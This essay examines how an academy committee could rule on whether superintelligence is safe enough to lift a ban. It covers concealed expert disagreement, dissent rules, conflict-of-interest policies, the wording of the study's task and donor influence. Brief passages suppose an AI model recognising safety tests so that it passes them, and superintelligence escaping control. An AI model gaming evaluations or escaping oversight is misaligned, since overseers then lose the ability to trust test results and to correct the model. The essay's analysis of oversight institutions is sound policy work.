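The objectors to the 1979 version made their disagreement public, but an earlier Academy panel on radiation did not. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, examines this panel, a group of geneticists who reported in 1956 on how much radiation people could safely receive. According to Dellsén's summary in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the panel published an agreed position on questions such as how many mutations a given dose would probably cause. It did not tell the public how far its members disagreed about how uncertain the results were or how to calculate them. The panel seems to have withheld this deliberately, for fear of losing its authority.

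Beatty calls such a position "jointly accepted", meaning that the members agree to let it stand as the group's view, whatever each of them believes. The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes him on two motives for doing this. One is paternalistic, in that experts may think the public is better off hearing a single piece of advice. The other is self-protection, since experts who contradict each other in public invite doubts about whether any of them knows the answer. Beatty adds that experts with a good record could point to it instead, so those with a poor record or none have the most reason to play down their disagreements. Nobody has a record of judging superintelligent systems, so the temptation to play down disagreements about them would be unusually strong.

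Joint acceptance can also be defended. Governments often have to act before the evidence is complete. The BEIR III committee considered the scientific basis for low-dose estimates inadequate but recognised that regulators needed some position on the risk. Dang also cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent weakens public support for environmental policy. And experts can compromise honestly. Macklin (1996), in *Disagreement, Consensus, and Moral Integrity*, describes a federal committee on past radiation experiments on people, whose members disagreed about how much evidence they needed before drawing ethical conclusions. They still reached consensus on almost all their findings, by a process that in her account preserved their integrity.

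These defences work best when a government needs a usable answer and does not much care how many experts share it. They are much weaker for a safety verdict under the Statement, because the government is asking whether experts agree. A panel that plays down its disagreements to give clear advice on radiation has simplified the advice, but a panel that did the same when asked whether scientists agree that superintelligence is safe could give a false answer.

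Openness about disagreement may weaken experts' authority less than the geneticists feared. Dellsén argues that when experts disagree on some questions, outsiders can have more reason to trust them on related questions where they agree. People who agree too easily tend to agree about everything, so visible disagreement is a sign that the experts have demanding standards. Disagreement elsewhere strengthens the case for trusting a consensus if that disagreement is more likely when the consensus is justified than when it is not.

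Open disagreement among scientists about related matters can be evidence that their agreement about one safeguard is well founded. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader gives an 80% chance that the agreement is well founded. Experts with a well-founded consensus disagree openly about related matters 60% of the time, while experts who agree too easily do so only 30% of the time. On learning of such a disagreement, the reader should raise the 80% to about 89%. A reader who thought disagreement was a sign of incompetence would lower the estimate instead. The argument does not support claims on which the experts are divided, but it could help a committee that agreed on the reliability of one safeguard while disagreeing about superintelligence as a whole.

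### What a committee's agreement implies about its field

If 10% of the experts in a field reject a claim, and an academy picks a committee of 15 from the field at random, each member has a 90% chance of accepting the claim. The chance that the committee contains no dissenter is then 0.9^15, or about 21%. The chances for other levels of disagreement are as follows.

| Share of the field that rejects the claim | Chance of no dissenter among 15 | Chance of two or fewer |
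|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 96% |
| 10% | 21% | 82% |
| 20% | 4% | 40% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 13% |

Unanimity in a random committee would be good evidence against a deep split in the field, but poor evidence against a dissenting minority of one in ten. The 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests a deep split, with 38% worried. A committee drawn at random from a field divided in that way would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including no worried members.

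Members of real committees are not chosen at random, which changes what their agreement shows. According to the Academies' account of their study process in an EPA document (2016), staff use the statement of task to work out what expertise and "balance of perspectives" a committee needs. Staff might give two seats to sceptics whether sceptics made up 5% of the field or 40%, so two dissents would not show how common the view was. Stevens's dissent in 1988, for instance, does not show how many scientists shared her opinion of animal research.

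Balance on a committee can also make its agreement more informative. If an academy appointed several prominent critics of alignment methods, and they accepted a favourable verdict after a year of studying the evidence, their agreement would count for more than unanimity among 15 people who had mostly agreed from the start. It would count for less if the critics had only agreed to let the text stand. If staff had regarded the critics as a fringe and appointed none, unanimity would mainly reflect the staff's choice of members. Readers would need to know what each member had thought beforehand, and the short biographies the Academies publish may not reveal this.

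An academy that wanted to know what most experts believe would do better to survey a broad sample of researchers, publish the questions and the response rate, and have the committee weigh the reasons behind the answers. It could also ask its own members to state separately, at the end, whether each of them believed the verdict or merely accepted it. Neither step would require the committee to disclose its confidential deliberations.

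### Whether one dissenter could block a verdict

A right to dissent would not let a single stubborn member keep the ban in place indefinitely, though AI developers might object that it would. Under the Academies' rules, a dissent does not stop publication, and BEIR III was published even though the committee's chairman rejected it. A requirement of unanimity would be far more likely to create a veto, because the majority would have to satisfy the last holdout or publish nothing. Dang compares minority reports with dissents on the US Supreme Court, where the majority's ruling is binding even when other justices dissent.

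The wording of the ban could restore the veto. If the law took a single dissent to mean there was no consensus, a random committee of 15 would fail the test 79% of the time even when 90% of the field agreed. Allowing two dissents would cut the failures to 18%, but about one committee in eight would then pass even when 30% of the field disagreed. Neither calculation would hold if the academy deliberately balanced the committee, because appointing sceptics would make a favourable verdict less likely to qualify. Counting dissenters on the committee is therefore a poor legal test of consensus.

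The content of a dissent matters more than the number of signatures. If one member found a way for a system to evade every test the committee relied on, that objection would deserve an answer even if the other 14 disagreed. A complaint that the report's tone was too optimistic would not show that the verdict was wrong. Because nobody reviews dissents, some will contain mistakes. Radford pointed out that a graph in Rossi's statement did not correct for the survivors' ages, which strongly affect cancer rates. A government could ask the committee to publish a reply to each dissent without changing the dissent.

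Dang thinks the most pressing danger is that special interests will use minority reports to cast doubt on sound findings, as the tobacco industry did with research it paid for. As a partial remedy, she proposes requiring signatures so that readers can see who is objecting. In a dispute over superintelligence, a member with ties to a developer might dissent from a finding that no method was safe enough. The dissent would not lift the ban, but politicians who wanted to repeal the ban could quote it from the academy's own report.

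A large group of objectors has more power than one dissenter. In 1979 a significant number of members persuaded the Academy to stop distributing a finished report, and the EPA waited 14 months for the replacement. If many members believed that a favourable verdict on superintelligence misrepresented their views, the government would have good reason to wait for the corrected version before lifting the ban, even though such a delay would frustrate a company hoping to build it.

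## Who could sit on the committee: expertise and conflicts of interest

An academy could choose people to judge the safety of superintelligence mainly from its own members or from alignment researchers. Few of its members work on alignment, although they have scientific reputations. Alignment researchers know the subject, but many work for AI companies or depend on them for money, computing power or access to models.

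### How scientists become academy members

Only members of the National Academy of Sciences may formally nominate someone, and they hold a final vote each April, according to the academy's *Membership Overview*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Getting in* describes at least four ballots, two within the section for the candidate's discipline and two of the whole membership.

The members may elect no more than 120 US citizens and 30 foreigners a year across all the sciences, so each section gains only a few people. Psychology, for example, gets two or three. Computer scientists have their own section, in the class for engineering and applied sciences, and an AI researcher might also enter through mathematics or psychology. A new field starts with few members who could nominate its researchers. At least one section has tried to correct for this by having a standing committee look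 for people whom nobody would otherwise nominate (National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Section Procedures*).

Members of the National Academy of Engineering also nominate candidates, peer committees assess them, and a membership committee then draws up the ballot. The academy honours engineering practice and the development of new technologies as well as research, so people who build AI systems inside companies fit its criteria more easily. It elected 130 regular members in February 2026, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Members Elected into the National Academy of Engineering* (2026).

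Scientists are often elected long after the work that earned them membership. In April 2026 the National Academy of Sciences elected John Jumper of Google DeepMind, a little over five years after his team amazed biologists in late 2020 with a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The same year it elected Albert Fert as an international member, 38 years after he discovered giant magnetoresistance in 1988. He had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2007. The limit on foreign members may explain part of his wait.

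None of the 145 members of the NAS's 2026 class has a job title or department that mentions AI safety or alignment. Those closest to the subject are probably Jumper, the machine-learning theorist Peter Bartlett, the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky, and Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI. One year's elections are a small sample of an academy with 2,705 active members, and relevant work may not show in a job title, as in Aaronson's case. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two famous scientists who worry about superintelligence, are Fellows of the Royal Society, but they were elected for research on neural networks, before either was known for warning about AI.

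### Whether non-members can fill the gap

A study committee does not have to consist of academy members. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) describes a search that includes thousands of outside professionals, and warns that leaving out a required discipline could seriously compromise a study. The election rules would not stop the Academies from filling half the seats with alignment researchers in their twenties.

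This reply deals with the formal barrier, but someone still has to choose the outsiders. The Academies' staff and the president of the NAS would choose from a field that few of their colleagues know well. In *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies*, a study by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health-advocacy group, Goozner and Maudlin (2006) urged the Academies to stop relying on existing boards and routine contacts to find candidates. Staff who need an immunologist can compare long publication records and ask immunologists among the members. To find an alignment expert, they would have to ask people whose own competence they could not easily check.

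### Whether anyone can recognise a good judge of alignment

A recent experiment measured how much experienced safety researchers agree about the quality of research in their own field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, using human judgments for comparison. The work came out of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

1. A Claude model wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, which the team had mostly derived from proposals by professional researchers.
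2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four of them rated the proposals for each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. It then checked these preferences against the scores of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

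The other researchers' scores matched the chosen preferences 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, the 77% figure covers only the clearest cases. Across all the first judgments, before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time. The 77% figure also rests on only 85 comparisons, so its sampling error is about nine points either way, and larger after accounting for proposals that appear in several pairs.

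Reviewers in other fields of AI research do not do much better at the same task. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports 56% agreement among human judges of research proposals in a Stanford experiment, compared with 66% and 72% among reviewers of finished papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers.

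The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, as a commenter pointed out on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*. A committee would have months, so it matters how many of the disagreements were due to haste. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers had found it confusing, or someone did not know of earlier work. More time would have prevented most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. Disagreement about how future AIs would behave would be central to the work of a committee on superintelligence.

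Pooling many judgments can help even when each is weak. If every pair of proposals has a right answer and researchers make their mistakes independently, agreement of 53% would mean that each researcher was right about 62% of the time, and a majority of 15 such researchers would be right about 84% of the time. Both assumptions are optimistic. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so they may share mistakes. Also, if the true rate of agreement was 50%, a larger committee would be no better than one person.

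None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody knows which proposals would have worked, and this is the basic difficulty in choosing judges of alignment. Staff can recognise some relevant skills from a researcher's public record, such as repeatedly breaking safeguards that others thought secure, or predicting how new models would behave before their release. Such a record is good evidence that someone can assess today's systems, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether a method will hold for a system far more capable than any yet built. No existing credential would be better evidence of that ability.

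### What the Academies count as a conflict

The National Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. Their 2003 policy defines a conflict as a financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give some person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The interest, usually financial, must be current and something the committee's work could directly affect. The interests of a member's spouse, minor children, employer and business partners also count. The rule applies however honest the member is, because its purpose is to avoid giving outsiders a reason to dismiss the report.

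A point of view is a position that someone holds for intellectual reasons or through close association with a group. It does not normally disqualify anyone. Staff try to balance the members' views, and turn away only those who will not consider evidence against their own. A scientist who had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* could serve on the same committee as one who had called the fear of human extinction absurd.

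The National Academies make an exception for unavoidable conflicts of interest, which they must disclose. They can appoint someone with a conflict if they cannot find the needed expertise in anyone without one. According to their *Disclosure of Unavoidable Conflict of Interest*, they appointed Rick Kittles on these grounds to a study that dealt with genomic research, although he had a financial interest in African Ancestry, a company that sells genetic tests.

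### How often critics have found conflicts

Critics have repeatedly found far more conflicts than the Academies have acknowledged. For CSPI, Goozner and Maudlin searched public sources for the financial ties of 320 people on 21 committees. They found that 56, or nearly one in five, had a direct conflict, defined as a tie within the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in the study. They also identified 66 people with pro-industry positions and only nine with close links to environmental or public-interest groups. The committees were not a random sample, since most dealt with disputed questions of health or environmental regulation, but a committee on superintelligence would be more like these than like one on astronomy.

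According to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, the Academies replied that CSPI's definition would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. Goozner also acknowledged finding no evidence that industry ties had altered any conclusion. He suspected that the ties made committees more timid, which would be hard to detect from outside.

A 2011 report on pain drew similar criticism because it argued for wider access to pain relief while opioid abuse was rising. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, cited news reports that nine of the 19 panel members had financial ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of working on the study. That count, too, may include ties that were not current when the panel met.

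The 2016 report on genetically engineered crops said the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its 20 members. Krimsky and Schwab, in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), checked patents, published papers, CVs and news articles for 2012 to 2016. They found that six members had ten relevant interests between them, five in patents and five in research funding from companies. All ten favoured the promotion of the technology, and the report had disclosed none of them.

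Krimsky and Schwab used a stricter standard than the Academies did. They set no minimum value and counted interests going back three years before the study. But they found that five of the six had a patent or company funding while the committee was working, so those interests seem to have been current under the Academies' own policy too. The evidence is weaker on how much the interests mattered, because universities and research foundations owned most of the patents listed, and the paper does not estimate what any member stood to earn. Krimsky and Schwab also disclosed commitments of their own. Schwab worked for the campaign group Food & Water Watch, and Krimsky was an unpaid board member of another advocacy organisation.

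The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in April 2017 that the Academies had at first rejected this analysis as unfair to their "tested and trusted" policies. The Academies had used about 5,500 experts the year before and had identified relevant conflicts in only 14 of them.

| Who counted | People examined | What counted as a conflict | Number with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Academies, 2016 | about 5,500 | a current interest under their own policy | 14 (0.3%) |
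| Goozner and Maudlin | 320 on 21 committees | a relevant tie within five years | 56 (18%) |
| Krimsky and Schwab | 20 on one committee | a relevant interest since 2012, of any size | 6 (30%) |
| News reports cited by POGO | 19 on one panel | a tie to an opioid maker within three years | 9 (47%) |

Much of the difference arises because the two sides define conflicts differently and the critics chose contentious committees. But it is too large for a government to ignore if it wants the public to accept a safety verdict. Using different definitions, an academy could correctly announce that its committee had no conflicts, and a journalist could correctly report, after a week's work, that a third of the members had conflicts because they had taken money from AI companies.

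### How the rules have changed

Within weeks of rejecting the crops analysis, the Academies agreed to review their policy. They immediately began printing disclosed conflicts, previously posted only online, in reports and reviewers' drafts, and applied the conflict rules to their own staff. Taylor, in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, reported that they were also considering whether to count past ties and change the minimum value.

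The new policy for study committees followed in September 2021. As POGO describes it, a conflict requires a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". Assets worth less than $15,000 do not count. The old minimum was $10,000, and Krimsky had wanted to abolish it. Research support does not count either if the funder awarded it on merit and placed no restrictions on the work or its publication. Members must disclose relevant relationships and public statements from the past five years, but these do not disqualify them. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers the boards that oversee the Academies' work, contains the same financial test and exemptions.

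POGO thought the new policy was still too weak, partly because of a study of wasted cancer drugs that the Academies had published in February 2021. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two of the study committee's 14 members. POGO found that seven others had current or past drug-company ties that the report did not mention. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served on the committee.

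### How the rules would apply to AI researchers

A favourable safety verdict would let AI companies resume what may be their most valuable project, so it would affect their finances about as directly as a committee's work can. Anyone who draws a salary from a frontier developer would have a conflict. A former employee who still held $1 million in shares would have one too, but if she sold them the week before her appointment, she would only need to disclose her old job. Because the minimum applies to each asset separately, a member could own $14,000 of stock in every publicly traded AI company without having a conflict.

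Most university researchers would pass the conflict-of-interest test. An unrestricted grant from a developer is exempt, even if it pays for a researcher's whole laboratory and the researcher hopes for another. Free computing power and early access to models are harder to classify. Under the 2003 policy, substantial non-financial research support could create a conflict when a committee was evaluating a research programme. For someone who studies the most capable models, access may matter more than money. If the developer can veto publications, the exemption for unrestricted support should not apply. If the developer attaches no conditions but could end the access at any time, the researcher would probably pass but would still have a strong reason not to offend the company.

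Another part of the 2003 policy excludes people from a committee whose central purpose is to evaluate their own work or their employer's. The inventor of an alignment method therefore could not sit on a committee formed to decide whether that method was good enough, although she could appear as a witness. In a small field, this would exclude some of the people who understood the method best.

Campaigners would qualify more easily than company employees. A group that campaigns for a ban has no product to sell, and any effect of the verdict on its donations would be hard to predict. Under the financial test, its staff would only have to disclose their point of view. The 2003 policy was stricter with leaders, saying that the current president of a society that took a fixed position might have a conflict. AI companies would complain if the rules barred their scientists but admitted their opponents'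 directors. The Academies could respond by excluding people from either side who were unwilling to change their minds, but they would then have to judge character, which a financial test avoids.

The rules also do not cover interests that a whole profession shares. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objects that ten of the 13 people on a provisional committee on whether research on monkeys and other primates is needed had used animals in research. Alignment researchers have a comparable stake in believing that their field can succeed. Many have spent their careers on it, and a finding that no existing method works would reflect badly on their work, though it might also bring the field more money.

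### A committee of 15 under a strict and a loose rule

Suppose staff listed the 15 people they most wanted on the committee, and then screened them under two rules. The people are invented. The loose rule is the Academies' 2021 policy. The strict rule follows POGO's proposals, which would exclude anyone with a relevant asset of any size, or with a relationship in the past ten years that could influence them or the public's view of their objectivity.

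| Candidate | Tie | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher at a developer | salary | out | out |
| Engineer who trains frontier models | salary and shares | out | out |
| Alignment researcher who left a developer two years ago | kept $1 million in shares | out | out |
| Alignment researcher who left a developer two years ago | sold all shares | in, disclosed | out |
| University alignment researcher | unrestricted grant from a developer | in | out |
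| University researcher who studies how models work internally | model access, with a developer's veto on publication | out | out |
| Specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities | current paid consultant to a developer | out | out |
| Machine-learning theorist | $10,000 in a developer's shares | in | out |
| Computer security expert | consulted for a developer four years ago | in, disclosed | out |
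| AI policy researcher | on the board of a group that wants a ban | in, disclosed | out |
| Statistician, aviation safety engineer, sociologist of organisations, cognitive scientist, government computer scientist | none | in | in |

The loose rule removes five people and leaves ten. The committee loses everyone who knows from current work how developers train and test their newest models. It keeps two of the six researchers who study alignment, the inner workings of models or their dangerous abilities. Five of the remaining ten still have a tie that an opponent of the verdict could publicise.

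The strict rule removes ten people and leaves five. Nobody could plausibly accuse these five of working for the industry, and they could judge whether a test had enough data or a company had a sound safety culture. But none of them would be a specialist in alignment, so the committee would struggle to decide whether a model had passed a test because it was safe or because it had recognised the test. The excluded experts could testify, much as they would to the working group of non-experts that the Royal Academy of Engineering's old procedures allowed. The five would then depend on witnesses with a stake in the answer, and might not know which questions to ask them.

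In practice, staff would look for replacements, and both rules permit exceptions. The strict rule would need many more exceptions, because few people have studied the most capable models without ever working for a developer or accepting its support. A sensible compromise would be to apply the loose rule, publish every tie from the past ten years when the names go out for comment, and allow two or three disclosed exceptions for people from competing developers. The academy could also require that most of the members with no ties support any favourable verdict. Researchers who would gain from lifting the ban could then explain the evidence to the committee without being able to lift the ban by their votes alone.

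## Who writes the question and who pays for the answer

Even a competent and disinterested committee may answer only the question in its statement of task, which other people settle before anyone joins the committee. At the National Academies, most requests come from sponsors, who negotiate the wording with staff and board members before the governing board's executive committee rules on it. According to the 2005 booklet, the executive committee considers how important and timely the question is, who will use the answer, whether enough scientific knowledge exists to support a study, and whether the institution is competent to carry it out. The sponsor has no control over the study once the task and budget are final, so a sponsor that wants a particular answer has its best chance of getting it while negotiating the wording.

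Reviewers hold the committee to its assigned task because a consensus report becomes the Academies' official position on that task. A finding on another subject would commit the Academies to a view on a question their governing board never approved. It would come from people whom staff had chosen to answer a different question. The rule also restrains committees that want to use a narrow study to campaign for a bigger budget or a new agency.

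The same limit applies to dissenters. The Academies' review guidelines limit a dissent to 5,000 words and bar it from raising issues outside the task. These terms are stricter than those printed in the 1980 radiation report. Reviewers may comment on a dissent, but its author need not reply. A member who thought the committee should have been asked a different question about superintelligence could not use a dissent to answer it.

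### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads so easily among cattle and pigs that the United States has kept research on the live virus off its mainland since 1937. Scientists studied it at a laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, for a replacement laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF). About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the town. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department's risk analysis. Congress then withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risks at the site and the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the assessment.

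Congress asked the Academy only to evaluate the department's risk assessment. According to the National Research Council's 2010 review, the committee "will not perform an independent evaluation of the safety of the NBAF". It could neither make its own estimate of the risk nor judge whether Kansas was a wise choice of site. When Congress ordered a revised assessment and a second review, the new committee also had to "restrict its findings to assessing the adequacy and validity" of the department's work, according to the National Research Council. Both of the department's assessments excluded terrorism and other deliberate attacks.

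The 2010 committee had some influence over what the department studied, because its task included an early look at the work plan. The department had planned to study little besides the airborne spread of foot-and-mouth virus. After discussions with the committee, it added Rift Valley fever. It later accepted recommendations to consider other pathogens, escape through waste or on contaminated objects, and economic losses beyond the local market.

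The finished assessment still had major shortcomings. Using the department's own results, the committee reported a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape during the laboratory's 50-year life and cause an infection outside it, with economic damage of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council added that the true risks and costs could be significantly higher, partly because the department had not considered routine work such as cleaning the large-animal rooms each day.

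In its revised 2012 assessment, the department put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at about 0.11%. The comparison of the two figures below assumes a constant yearly risk.

| Assessment | Chance over 50 years | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 70% | about 1 in 42 |
| 2012 | about 0.11% | about 1 in 46,000 |

The yearly risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years. The real difference is larger, because the first figure covers only outbreaks by the two most likely routes, while the second covers any release, whether or not an animal caught the disease.

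Better building plans explained some of the fall, but the second committee thought that unjustified assumptions had also lowered the figure. In National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, the committee gave several reasons:

- For at least one route of escape, the department assumed that the staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories, and gave little justification.
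- It treated every failure as independent of the others, although one cause can defeat several safeguards at once.
- It multiplied a series of optimistic values together. Three values that are each ten times too low will make the result a thousand times too low, which would account for nearly all of the difference between the two assessments.
- It assumed that emergency plans and equipment that did not yet exist would be ready when the laboratory opened.

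The committee also thought the department had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, and it considered the building plans sound. It concluded that the assessment was "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks", but it did not say whether the laboratory itself would be safe.

Congress had required only that the reviews be finished, whatever they concluded, and the department went on to build the laboratory for $1.25 billion. When it opened in May 2023, officials expected to wait more than a year before working with dangerous pathogens, Fortune (2023) reported. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) found that Homeland Security had not properly configured the laboratory for high-containment work with animals or completed the checks needed to license it. In July 2026 the laboratory was still limited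 to the two lowest of four biosafety levels. Foot-and-mouth virus requires the third, so there is no experience yet from which to judge which estimate was closer.

The 2012 committee warned that a risk assessment is valid only if people build, maintain and run the facility as the assessors assumed. A verdict that an alignment method works would have the same weakness if the committee's task required it to assume that developers would apply the method correctly.

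### How the wording of a task can shape the verdict

A sponsor can influence a verdict through at least five choices in the task.

- It can limit the options that the committee compares. Homeland Security had considered six sites, but the reviewers could not say whether another would be safer. A committee on superintelligence might have to choose between building it now and banning it forever, without considering a ten-year wait for better methods.
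- It can choose a flattering baseline. The department argued in 2010 that its laboratory was far less likely to start an outbreak than infection from an outside source. The committee found too little evidence for this, but even a correct comparison with a large existing danger can make a substantial new one look small.
- It can set the time horizon. On the 2010 figures, the chance of an outbreak is about 2.4% in one year, 21% in ten years and 70% in 50.
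- It can assign the burden of proof. When the evidence is weak, a committee asked whether a project has been shown to be safe will give a different answer from one asked whether it has been shown to be dangerous.
- It can leave things out. A task on superintelligence could omit theft of the system or careless use by its developer, much as the Kansas assessments omitted terrorism. The charge to the 2020 commission on heritable genome editing left aside whether society should permit the practice at all.

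A committee can narrow its subject further when it interprets the task. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $309,441 grant for a National Academies study of machine learning in settings where a failure could cause physical harm. The grant was part of its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The National Academies wrote a task that covered "very large or complex models" and allowed findings but no recommendations. In its report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the committee concentrated on physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid rather than chatbots, and placed the broader debate about AI safety outside its scope.

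The committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of the standards for such systems. A leading image-recognition program was right 97% of the time on a well-known test, while engineers commonly require a system to fail no more than once in a billion. The finding has no bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, even though a newspaper could accurately report that the Academies had found AI not yet safe enough.

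### Three tasks on superintelligence

Suppose a government asks an academy about a new alignment method, and staff draft three versions of the task.

1. The committee will determine whether the evidence shows that superintelligence built with this method will be safe and controllable.
2. The committee will determine whether the evidence shows that superintelligence built with this method will be unsafe or uncontrollable.
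3. The committee will determine whether building superintelligence with this method will be safer over the next ten years than keeping the ban.

The committee has the same evidence in each case, which is invented for this example. Researchers tried 300 times to make today's best models escape control, and the method prevented escape every time. Nobody has tried the method on a superintelligence. The committee estimates that a superintelligence built with the method would have a 5% chance of escaping control. It also estimates a 20% chance that, despite the ban, someone will secretly build one without the method within ten years, and a 50% chance that such a system would escape.

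Under the first task, the answer is no. Even for today's models, 300 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the evidence for superintelligence is much weaker. Under the second task, the answer is also no, because an untested method has not been shown to fail. The government could truthfully announce the first result as "no proof that superintelligence is safe" and the second as "no proof that superintelligence is dangerous".

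The answer to the third task is yes. If a legal superintelligence would prevent anyone from building a secret one, building it carries a 5% risk, while keeping the ban for ten years carries a 10% risk (20% × 50%). This result depends heavily on the time horizon and the options. Over one year, the ban would be safer, with a risk of only about 1%. It would also be safer over ten years if better enforcement cut the chance of a secret project from 20% to 5%, which would lower the risk under the ban to 2.5%. But a committee limited to the third task could not recommend better enforcement.

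Only the first task is close to the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to lift the ban would have good reason to prefer one of the other two, and could defend either as a neutral scientific question.

### Donors to the institution

A sponsor pays for one study, but an academy also takes gifts for its general work, and its officials may hope for more from the same donors. In April 2023 the New York Times reported that the National Academy of Sciences had accepted about $19 million from the Sackler family. Some family members led Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and the Academies were advising the government on opioids at the time. More than 75 academy members, eight of them Nobel laureates, soon demanded an explanation. *National Academies members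 demand answers about Sacklers donations*, a second Times article reprinted by Artdaily, reports that two members had privately urged officials in 2017 to cut the connection. It also names the drug company Merck, the medical-device maker Medtronic, Chevron and Google as donors. Google develops frontier AI, so a committee on superintelligence would be judging the business of one of its own institution's donors.

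The National Academies replied in their *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that no Sackler money had ever supported an advisory study on opioids, and that they had listed the gifts in their annual treasurer's reports. They had stopped using the money in 2019. The National Academy of Medicine (2023) explained that the money had paid for a prize, lectures and conferences, and for part of an initiative on human genome editing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called some of these distinctions legalistic. In April 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked a court to let it remove the Sackler name and combine the money into a fund for research on crises in society (National Academies, *NAS Seeks Court's Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds*, 2024).

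The reply is a good answer to the charge that the Sacklers bought a report, but not to the suspicion that an institution will go easy on an industry that supports it. Keeping donations out of particular studies cannot remove that suspicion. Neither the reply nor the criticism contains direct evidence that the gifts changed a conclusion.

The wording of the task may have had more effect. In its 2011 report on pain, a committee estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain, a figure that drug companies used to defend wide prescribing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later put the number between 17 million and 52 million. The National Institutes of Health paid for the whole study, at the request of Congress. The National Academy of Medicine lists five parts of the request, which were to measure the burden of pain, find barriers to care, identify undertreated groups,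 discuss tools for managing pain and look for partnerships. None of them mentions addiction. Several committee members had ties to painkiller companies, but even a committee without such ties would have leaned toward more treatment if it had answered this request faithfully.

### Remedies

The simplest way to remove a sponsor's influence over the question is to do without a sponsor. The National Academies can pay for a study from their own funds, as they did for a review of climate science in 2025. Cost should not prevent this, since the grant for the machine-learning study was less than half of 1% of the $71.7 million that the Academies raised from private donors in 2025, according to their *Donor Impact Report*. But their endowment consists of earlier gifts, which included the Sackler money. The academy's own leaders would also gain control of the question, and a government could more easily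 ignore an answer it had not asked for. The openness rules in 5 U.S.C. 1014 would not apply, because no agency would be a party to the study.

An academy could also refuse gifts from companies with a stake in the verdict. The National Academy of Medicine's programme on the opioid epidemic already accepts no money from sponsors whose main financial interest is in making or selling drugs. Before starting work on superintelligence, an academy could stop accepting money from frontier developers and promise to accept none for several years after the verdict.

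Having several sponsors would make it harder for any one of them to dictate the task. The National Academies avoid sponsors that people may see as advocates for particular policies, so several government agencies with different interests would be more acceptable than an AI company balanced against a campaign for the ban. But every sponsor must agree to a substantial change once a study is under way, so each additional sponsor can veto the correction of a bad question. The contract should therefore let the committee revise the task during its first two months without the sponsors' approval.

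Publishing a draft of the task would cost little and probably be more effective. American law lets the public comment on a committee's members, but doesn't provide for comment on its task. With a month for comment, critics could have pointed out that the second sample task reversed the burden of proof and that the third omitted better enforcement. Companies and campaigners would send many self-interested comments, but the academy could reply to the arguments whatever their motive.

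The committee's members will often notice gaps that everyone else has missed, as the 2010 committee did when it persuaded Homeland Security to study more pathogens. But they could also replace a hard question with one they can agree on. The academy should publish any revised task beside the original, with the committee's reasons. If the ban states the condition for lifting it, the committee should be free to add questions but should still have to answer whether that condition has been met, even if the answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

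## Estimating a risk and deciding that it is acceptable

The word "safely" in the *Statement on Superintelligence* combines a risk assessment with an acceptable-risk judgment. A risk assessment covers what harm could occur, how likely it is and how uncertain the answer is. An acceptable-risk judgment is a decision about whether that risk is worth taking, which depends on values as well as facts. If a committee put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, Yoshua Bengio would have to call the system unsafe by his strict standard, while Max Tegmark would first have to ask how large the benefits were.

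### The American academies' position since 1983

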